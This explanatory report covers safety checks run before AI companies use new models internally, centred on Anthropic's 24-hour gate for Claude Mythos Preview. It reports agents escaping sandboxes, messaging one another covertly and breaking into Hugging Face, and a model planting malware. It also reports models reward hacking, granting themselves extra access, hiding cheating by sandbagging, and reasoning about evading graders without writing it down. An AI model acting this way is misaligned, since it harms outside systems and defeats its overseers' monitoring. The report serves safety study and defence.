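# Safety checks between the end of AI training and large-scale internal use

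## From a finished training run to company-wide use of AI agents

When an AI company finishes training a large model, its own staff usually use it for weeks or months before any customer sees it. They use it to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, though legal definitions vary. Most safety testing developed around public release, which comes later. A company that wants to test a model before relying on it has less time, from the first version good enough to use until mass internal use, when most staff or large numbers of automated agents can reach the company's systems with it.

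### Why training has no clean end

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training adjusts the weights in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm changes the weights step by step so that the model predicts the next piece of text more accurately. Post-training turns this general predictor into a model that follows instructions and finishes tasks. Some post-training uses worked examples, but much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

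Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints (or snapshots at some companies). A late checkpoint will usually run as a working model, so one training run yields several candidates for use, and a company can use one while reinforcement learning continues on the next. As Kwon and Casper point out, companies have even less reason to keep an internal model at a fixed version, because no customer depends on one. The company can keep training the model on its private data and connecting it to its other systems. Test results for one checkpoint may not hold for the checkpoint that replaces it a week later.

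OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models stay in sealed-off computing environments during research. Models in internal deployment undergo close monitoring and tests of alignment, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intend. Reinforcement learning makes research harder to separate from use, since a model in training may already run commands and write code to complete its practice tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation.

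### What an agent inside the company can reach

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a browser. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, describes a typical case in which the company's model Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research, and agents now do some of both.

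Customers run agents too, but on their own files, and they reach the model through an interface that the developer meters, logs and restricts. Kwon and Casper list what an agent inside the company may have in addition:

- read access to the company's private code, and write access to experimental code;
- the ability to start training runs on the company's computing clusters;
- connections to other internal AI systems, which it can call on with little human involvement.

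Employees may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions and behavioural guidelines, which customers can do only within limits. All of this access depends on credentials, the keys and passwords that identify a user. An agent with an engineer's credentials can do most of what the engineer can, but faster and in many copies.

Companies often use versions of their models internally that have fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. A "helpful-only" model, for example, is one that developers have trained to comply with any request. According to Kwon and Casper, companies accept more risk in return for a more useful research tool because the users are known employees in an environment the company controls. Safety testers also have reason to want helpful-only models, because they learn little about whether a model can plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try.

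### The scale of internal use

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked less in total than people did, according to the company's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000.

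The figures had changed a lot by October, when the median was $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The same report found that agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

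Running time doesn't show whether an agent is producing anything of value, so OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so better choices of task may explain part of the gain. Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models to users. The 79% figure matters more to a safety team, because an agent that monitors a training run is already working on the next model.

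Anthropic's figures use different measures but show the same trend. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad request under human supervision. This measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

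### How an unreleased model can do harm

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made the general case for testing models before internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Cars undergo crash tests and toys undergo choking tests before sale because the buyer bears most of the danger, but a powerful AI model still inside the company can endanger people who never use it. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens, which call for strong security long before anything leaves the laboratory. It asked companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well as before release.

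That April, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, took the argument further in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper concentrated on two scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly hands its research to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the other, the model does as it is told, and the company quietly gains enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. METR had raised a related danger, that a few employees might secretly misuse a powerful model.

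In early 2025 much of this was conjecture. By mid-2026 there were incidents to examine, and the clearest involved damage to a company's own systems. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. After its agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. METR, which had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had separately concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records this conclusion and uses the term for a group of agents that keeps working on its own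 without any human knowing.

A model's weights are at risk of theft from the moment they exist. METR noted that a company can stop the harm from a model's use by withdrawing it from the public or telling staff to stop using it, but the weights of an idle model remain worth stealing. Weights have also become more valuable to thieves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had preliminary evidence of this on 7 August and moved work on the model into more secure environments. Wide internal use makes the weights harder to protect because more people, machines and agents come into contact with the model.

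Harm to safety research or training data would be harder to notice. Agents write evaluation code, prepare data and start training runs, so their errors or deliberate changes can affect later models and the tests meant to catch such problems. Kwon and Casper argue that when a system can change the code other systems depend on and launch the runs that shape their behaviour, no single inspection captures the combined risk. Stix and colleagues raised the possibility, without a recorded case, that scheming models could replace human safety researchers. Later checks would help least in that scenario, because the suspected model would have helped to build them.

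The remaining danger is that AI development is accelerating while human attention has not grown to match. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

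OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models that do the same. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

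### The argument against delaying public release

The mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company may increase the danger from an untested model by delaying its release while staff keep using it, even though the delay looks cautious.

A company uses a model for AI research, that model helps to build a stronger one, and the stronger one eventually reaches the public. If the earlier model has unintended goals, or serves only a handful of people, its successor may inherit the problem. A strict test just before public release then comes too late. The stronger model might behave well only for the test, and competition might lead the company to release it regardless. Delaying release also has drawbacks, because outside researchers cannot study the model, defenders cannot use it, and the public and most of government do not know what the company has.

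The same essay raises several objections. Delaying public release probably reduces the near-term risk that someone will use a model to build a bioweapon or mount a cyberattack, and it might be a useful first step towards slowing internal use. Release also gives competitors a better tool for their own AI research, which may be its biggest drawback. The essay tentatively concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. For models close to automating AI research, a footnote goes further and favours public release before the company uses them for that research.

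That last proposal would reverse present practice, and it is hard to reconcile with the misuse risks the essay acknowledges. The essay's main argument does, however, lend some support to METR and Apollo Research. A check before internal use delays access for both staff and the public, so it need not widen the gap between the AI available to each, whereas a check only before public release widens that gap for as long as internal work continues.

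### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, is an example of how the stages can be timed. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. This gap appears in the first row of the table below. The dates come from *Beware delaying public deployment*, except for the date of the April announcement, which comes from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

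| Date in 2026 | Stage | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | **The gap:** training yields a first usable version, and Anthropic runs a 24-hour check on it | The teams that train and test it |
| 24 February | Internal deployment of that first version | Anthropic staff and the agents they run |
| 7 April | Public announcement, 42 days later | Staff and selected outside partners |
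| Late June | Still no public release, four months after internal use began | Staff and selected outside partners |

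## How short the gap is, and what can be done before it opens

Until February 2026, Anthropic set aside no time for safety testing between training and internal use, so the gap was close to zero. Staff could start using a checkpoint as soon as the company judged it ready from tests run during training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Early checkpoints went straight into coding tools with features such as auto mode, in which an agent works without a person approving each step.

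### Recorded gaps

Anthropic changed its practice for Mythos Preview because early results from training suggested a large jump in ability. The company worried that a misaligned model could act against it from inside its systems. It kept the first deployable version out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while a small group tested the model. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block, and wide internal use began on 24 February. If their review came after the 24 hours, the gap was slightly longer than a day. Staff then used the model for about 42 days before the announcement on 7 April.

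The check covered the first deployable version. Anthropic kept training the model and changed the training several times in response to what it saw in internal use. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents it recorded involved these earlier versions.

Anthropic committed to repeating the check on future models. On 9 June it released two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The introduction to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't give a date for the start of internal use, and the contents list has no heading for a check before that use. The same is true of the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic may still have run the check, but outsiders cannot work out the length of the gap from a release date alone. The 5.1 models' knowledge runs to June 2026, so the last of their training, any internal use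 of the resulting version and the release tests must together have taken at most about three months.

| Model | Check before internal use | Start of internal use | Announcement or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models before Mythos Preview | Tests during training only | As soon as Anthropic judged a checkpoint ready | Varies |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 hours | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
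| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No heading in the card's contents list | No date in the card's introduction | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | No heading in the card's contents list | No date in the card's introduction | 1 September 2026 |

Some models never reach the public, so they have no release date. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses one that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends it for internal use only. Anthropic's report covers the period up to 15 July, so the company had the model by then.

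Dates for OpenAI's models need similar care. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an internal research model was undergoing cybersecurity evaluations by 26 June 2026, but evaluations can run for weeks before or after staff start using a model. Reconstructing the gap for a GPT model or a Google Gemini model requires the date of the first deployable checkpoint and the date when the company opened it to staff, neither of which can be inferred from the public launch date.

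### What makes the gap shorter or longer

While a company tests a new model, its staff have to work with the old one, which holds them back more in some kinds of work than in others. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi. On a broader index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. A delay to Model 2 would therefore have set Anthropic back most in AI research, which is also where a flawed model could do lasting damage to its successors.

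Frequent checkpoints add to the time pressure. If a company gets a better checkpoint every five days and a full check takes seven, nobody will ever have finished testing the newest one. The company can test less each time, or test only some checkpoints and assume that the ones in between behave similarly. A company that imposes a fixed wait also has to decide which checkpoint the wait starts from.

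Competition also discourages checks before internal use, although Anthropic's chief executive thinks it can help too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepted that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He argued that good practices also spread, because they attract job candidates, which makes rivals more interested in copying them. That argument depends on candidates knowing about the practice. If a company adds three days of testing before internal use, its researchers lose three days of using the model, and the company gets credit only if it makes the testing public.

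Automated testing shortens the gap by doing reading that people would otherwise have to do. Before publishing the August risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A person would need most of a day just to read the 186-page report. The model began its review by noting that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's own assessment, so a company that saves time this way has to decide how far to trust the result.

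Other parts of a check are hard to speed up because some tasks have steps that each depend on the one before. In a set of cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic later investigated, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. More computers would allow more runs at once, but a 34-hour run still would not finish within a 24-hour check.

Expert review also takes a long time. Anthropic's full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, which continued after internal use began, took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and could draw on tens or hundreds of thousands more from targeted tests. If 20 specialists split 500 hours of such work evenly, for example, each would need 25 hours, which is more than a full day of continuous work.

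Repairs are the least predictable part. Fixing a fault in the test software may take an hour, whereas a fault in the model may require more training and a new checkpoint, which then needs its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning while the company built new monitoring. Approval can take a few hours if the right people are available and have usable results, but much longer if they ask a question that requires another test.

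### Calculating the gap

The tests in a well-planned check run side by side, so the team waits only for the slowest. Someone then has to compile the results before anyone can decide. Project planners call this kind of chain, in which each step must wait for the one before, the critical path. For a check before internal use, it gives a simple formula:

**Gap = longest test + compiling results + decision**

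Suppose that in a hypothetical check the longest test takes 14 hours, compiling the results takes 4 and the decision takes 3. The gap is 21 hours, so a team with a 24-hour limit has 3 hours to spare. If the test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and records what it does, fails 6 hours into the longest test, the team has to restart the test from the beginning and the gap becomes 27 hours.

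| Illustration | Hours lost | Longest test | Compiling | Decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 21 hours |
| The harness fails at hour 6 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 27 hours |
| A rehearsal a week earlier reveals the same fault | 0 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 21 hours |

In the second case, the team is three hours short. It could ask for an extension. It could cut the second attempt from 14 hours to 11, but the longest tasks would go unfinished. Or it could compile the results in one hour instead of four, which in practice means reading fewer transcripts. A late failure can therefore weaken a check that still finishes on time, and the people who approve the model may not realise this unless the team reports what it left out.

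The formula also helps a team decide where to focus. Cutting a nine-hour test to five hours saves no time overall if a 14-hour test is running in parallel. A failure in a short test may not cause a delay either. If an eight-hour test fails at hour 5 and restarts, it finishes at hour 13, an hour before the longest one. A team with limited time to rehearse should start with the longest tests.

All this assumes the company has enough computers and people to run every test at once. If the same two security specialists must run a ten-hour test and then a six-hour one, those count as a single test of 16 hours, and the gap grows from 21 hours to 23.

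Technical failures are also more likely than they seem when a check has many parts. Anthropic's 24-hour check had roughly a dozen. If each of 12 tests has a 5% chance of a technical failure on its first full run, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 46%. If rehearsal cut each test's failure rate to 1%, that chance would fall to 11%.

### Evaluations and reviews during training

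A company can start gathering evidence about a model long before the first deployable checkpoint exists. Anthropic regularly ran automated behavioural audits while it was training Mythos Preview. In these audits, one model simulates users and situations to probe another, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The team cannot use results from an early checkpoint to clear a later one, but it can use them to decide what to prepare for. Anthropic arranged the 24-hour check because of evidence from training.

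The audits gave less warning about behaviour. They were poor at simulating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst problems later appeared. Anthropic acknowledged that when it first deployed the early versions internally, it did not know how much risk they posed. It has since extended the audits and added tests for those problems.

The company can also inspect the training itself. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each with a practice task, tools for attempting it and a way of scoring the result. A badly built environment can reward cheating, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model might get a high score by altering the test a program has to pass instead of fixing the program.

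Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a review of environments before training. Reviewers looked for opportunities to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its scoring, and they found and fixed many problems. Anthropic did not measure how effective the review was, but it knows some faulty environments got through because it saw the resulting behaviour in training. A separate review looked for environments that might reward a model for pursuing broad goals in the outside world, or for gaining resources and influence. None scored highly, and people who checked the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying.

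Once training starts, automated monitors can read the model's attempts at its practice tasks. For Mythos Preview, they found some reward hacking and cases in which the model, when blocked, gave itself more access to the computer it was working on. Staff later saw similar behaviour in real use. Anthropic therefore had relevant evidence before the gap opened, but it could not tell from training how the behaviour would carry over to real work. A safety team in this position could respond to such a finding by designing a specific test to run during the gap, even if nobody yet knows how serious the behaviour is.

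How much these monitors miss is uncertain. Anthropic tested them on known examples of bad behaviour, but clarified in a correction dated 10 April that the test covered one key component, not the full monitoring system (Anthropic, 2026). Monitors that read only text can also miss reasoning that the model does not write down. In a small number of training episodes, analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, while its written reasoning did not mention this. In one of these episodes, it was reasoning about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

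Using the same tests for training and approval is also risky, because a model may learn to pass them without improving in other situations. Except in its review of training behaviour, Anthropic used different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios for the assessment than it used in training. As a related precaution after the incidents of summer 2026, the company built a classifier to flag dangerous behaviour in its riskier training environments, and modified it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

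### Rehearsals and pass criteria

One improvement Anthropic identified in reviewing its 24-hour check was to rehearse the tests and red-teaming (attempts by specialists to provoke bad behaviour) on an even earlier checkpoint, to find technical problems in advance. It said it was investing in such rehearsals for future models.

A useful rehearsal covers the whole critical path. The team runs each test to the end, because a harness that works for an hour may still fail in the sixth hour. The team also records how long each test takes, compiles the results and gives them to the people who will make the real decision. Those people may find that they need a comparison nobody has prepared. The rehearsal results provide that comparison by showing how the earlier checkpoint behaved on the same tests.

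Rehearsing on an earlier checkpoint has limits. A more capable model may work on a task for longer before giving up, so the rehearsal timings can be too low. It may also reach parts of the test environment that its predecessor never found. A successful rehearsal is therefore good evidence that the software works, but weaker evidence that the environment will contain the new model.

The team can agree on pass criteria before there are any results to argue about. The main points to settle are:

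- which findings block internal use automatically, and which call for judgement;
- what happens if a test does not finish, or finishes with part of its data missing;
- who makes the decision, and who does so if that person is away;
- which events during a test require the team to stop it at once.

Agreeing on these points early matters because the pressure to proceed is greatest once a better model is ready. thezvi argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur" in the rush to release. But he expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it without appearing dangerous. Fixed criteria can also be badly chosen, in which case they may hold up a safe model or let a dangerous one through. A company can reduce that risk by allowing exceptions, provided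 that someone outside the testing team has to approve them and record the reason.

### Confirming that the test environment is isolated

Tests of dangerous abilities take place in a sandbox, a set of computers that is supposed to have restricted or no access to the internet and the company's other systems. The isolation has to work before the first test. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, so a cybersecurity test may be the riskiest thing the model does before anyone approves it for ordinary work.

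OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had reached outside systems during such tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described both cases as models escaping internal testing. The word "escape" suits OpenAI's case better, because the internet connection in Anthropic's case had been left open.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's problems began in training, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent received a practice task that required internet files it had no permission to reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible, and a review of training environments is supposed to find such faults. The agent tried to get around the restriction and failed. Over the next few weeks, other agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service they were allowed to use for installing software. By 26 May some agents had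 gained access to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents used the software service so heavily that it crashed. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, spent 5 and 6 July on repairs, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

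Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the restart. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find material that would help with their evaluation tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other companies' environments, including that of a Modal Labs customer. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

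OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in seven to nine days after it happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. If a company takes a week to notice that a model attacked someone else's computers during a test, a 24-hour check can finish and the model can be in use across the company before anyone knows.

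An internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The prototype had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. That may have taught it to look for such routes, although the sequence of events does not prove it. If the training did have this effect, a leak in a training environment can change the model itself, and closing the leak afterwards will not undo the change.

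#### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth. In each case, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

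Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. One internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so a company cannot count on a model to notice a faulty sandbox and stop.

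The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the earliest incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

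Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, and added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

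#### Checking the isolation

To confirm that a sandbox is closed, someone has to try to reach the internet from inside it, using the same configuration as the real test. A partner's assurance is not enough, and neither is a line in the instructions telling the model that it is offline. In Anthropic's case, a single attempted connection would probably have revealed the error. OpenAI's case would have been harder to catch, because the agents got out through a service they had permission to use. Testers would have had to check every permitted route and work out what a skilled attacker could do with it.

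The company should also test the alarm. An attempted connection should alert someone who has the authority to stop the run and knows when to do so. It helps if the alarm responds to network traffic rather than to what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitors to the same conclusion. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

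Most of this work can be finished before the new checkpoint arrives, but any later change to the environment makes the results outdated. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July fixed the weakness its investigators had found, but agents got out through a different one within days. After a repair, the team needs to repeat the whole isolation check before it restarts the tests, and the time this takes counts towards the gap if the checkpoint has already arrived.

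## What fits in one day: the check on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 24-hour check in February 2026 is the best-documented example of a gate, a rule that blocks a stage of use until a team has finished named tests and someone has approved the results. In its April system card, Anthropic listed the main tests, summarised the findings and acknowledged that it learned of the most worrying behaviour only after staff had started using the model.

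### How the day worked

The gate covered internal tools that let a model act as an agent, such as Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Only a small testing group could use the model while the gate was in force.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of activity inside the network) ran roughly a dozen light tests in parallel. They combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. To make a single recommendation, the team has to work out how the results fit together. For example, if one test suggests that the model can recognise when it is being tested, good results on the others mean less.

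Anthropic called the exercise a coarse go/no-go check on the most acute risks. It published few figures from that day, but its later, fuller assessment used many of the same methods and gives a good idea of how they work.

### The automated behavioural audit

The team ran a scaled-up version of the automated behavioural audit that Anthropic had used during training. Its input is a list of mostly handwritten scenarios. A scenario might involve a user who wants help with fraud, or a chance for the model to disable a safety measure.

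For each scenario, the investigator model writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, or insert text that the target supposedly wrote earlier (called prefilling). The judge model then scores the target on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users or using tools recklessly. In the full assessment, two investigator models each worked through about 1,150 scenarios, making about 2,300 sessions in total.

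The check produces average scores to compare with those of earlier models, and transcripts for people to read. A clear rise in a serious misbehaviour would be a bad result. So would a single convincing transcript of the model working against its users or the company, even if the averages looked good.

The choice of investigator affects what the audit finds. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was far better as an investigator than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and drew out concerning behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Their results agreed on the overall comparison between models but differed in the details. A team that uses only its old model as the investigator may miss specific problems on the first day.

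### The same audit with evaluation awareness suppressed

A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is probably being tested. The team therefore repeated the audit while suppressing this recognition, called evaluation awareness, inside the network.

The method starts with pairs of similar prompts, one in which an agent recognises that it is being tested and one in which it does not. Researchers record the network's activity on both and subtract one recording from the other, which leaves a pattern that roughly corresponds to recognising a test. They can then weaken this pattern while the model works through the audit scenarios. They also weaken random, unrelated patterns to check whether any interference with the network changes behaviour.

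The key result is the difference between the two audits. If a model behaves much worse when its awareness of being tested is suppressed, its good scores in the ordinary audit probably depended on that awareness.

In a larger experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, suppression moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful user requests. The model still scored better than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

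This is only partly reassuring. Researchers could weaken the patterns only slightly before the model's output began to break down, so some awareness may have remained. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not used suppression in its most realistic audit sessions, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers.

There was good reason to worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined the final model's internal activity and found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns in audit conversations, usually with no mention of it in the text. In a sample of real internal coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. The audit's more dramatic scenarios may explain part of the difference, since the coding sessions rarely involved high stakes.

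### Sandbagging checks

AI companies test whether a model could help with dangerous work, such as making biological weapons. A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. A model might instead sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring.

This check uses transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests. A grader model looks for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted work, and a researcher reads the transcripts it flags. Evidence that the model held back is a bad result, because it means the company can't rely on the model's capability scores.

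In the full assessment, Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts this way. The grader flagged 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts, and one of them showed possible sandbagging on review. In that case, the task was to train a small model and submit its predictions. Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and built several unfairly accurate solutions. It then submitted one of the less accurate ones because a near-perfect result "would look suspicious".

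Anthropic did not consider this a typical case of sandbagging, since the model seemed to be hiding its cheating rather than its ability. But the grader had plenty of evidence because the model wrote down its reasoning, and it would be much harder for this method to catch a model that deliberately underperformed without writing about it.

### Reasoning without visible text

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token requires one pass through the network. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and automated monitors can read it. The team measured how much Mythos Preview could work out in a single pass, with no written reasoning.

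One way to measure how much a model relies on written reasoning is to compare its performance on mathematics problems with and without it. A small gap would be a bad result because it would mean the model could plan something complicated without writing anything a monitor could read.

Mythos Preview was substantially stronger than its predecessor at single-pass reasoning, but Anthropic reported that it could still handle much longer mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning. The company concluded that the model was probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic that its written reasoning never mentioned. This conclusion does not rule out simpler misbehaviour, such as doing slightly worse work on purpose, which may need little planning.

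A training error made this measurement more important. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the software that scored the model's work could see the model's written reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview.

### Replaying a week of real work

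In a replay test, a team runs a new model on recorded tasks from real internal use and inspects what it does. The test of Mythos Preview used a week of prompts that staff had given to coding agents, and automated monitors reviewed the output. Bad results would include deleting files without permission, searching for passwords, or bypassing a restriction the user clearly intended.

The main advantage of a replay is realism, because the prompts come from a real company and nobody has to invent a convincing one. It can also reveal ordinary carelessness, which scenarios about fraud or sabotage may miss.

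Its weakness is that staff wrote the prompts for the old model. People give a better model harder work, and Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview with more permissions and less supervision than earlier models. A recording made before the change contains little of this riskier work. A team could partly make up for that by also giving the new model tasks that staff had considered too difficult for the old one.

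Anthropic later built a narrower test from the same kind of material. Researchers took internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often than Opus 4.6, but how much less often depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used.

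### Recent behaviour in training

Reinforcement learning produces far more examples of a new model's behaviour than any test that fits in a day, so the team also reviewed the model's recent attempts at its practice tasks. A model summarised each transcript and rated how surprising or concerning it was, and researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. The worst finding would be behaviour that served some purpose other than finishing the task, but a pattern of cheating that training kept rewarding would also be serious.

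Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. The model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. It always used the access to finish its task. The review flagged it in about 0.2% of episodes for giving itself more access to the computer it was working on.

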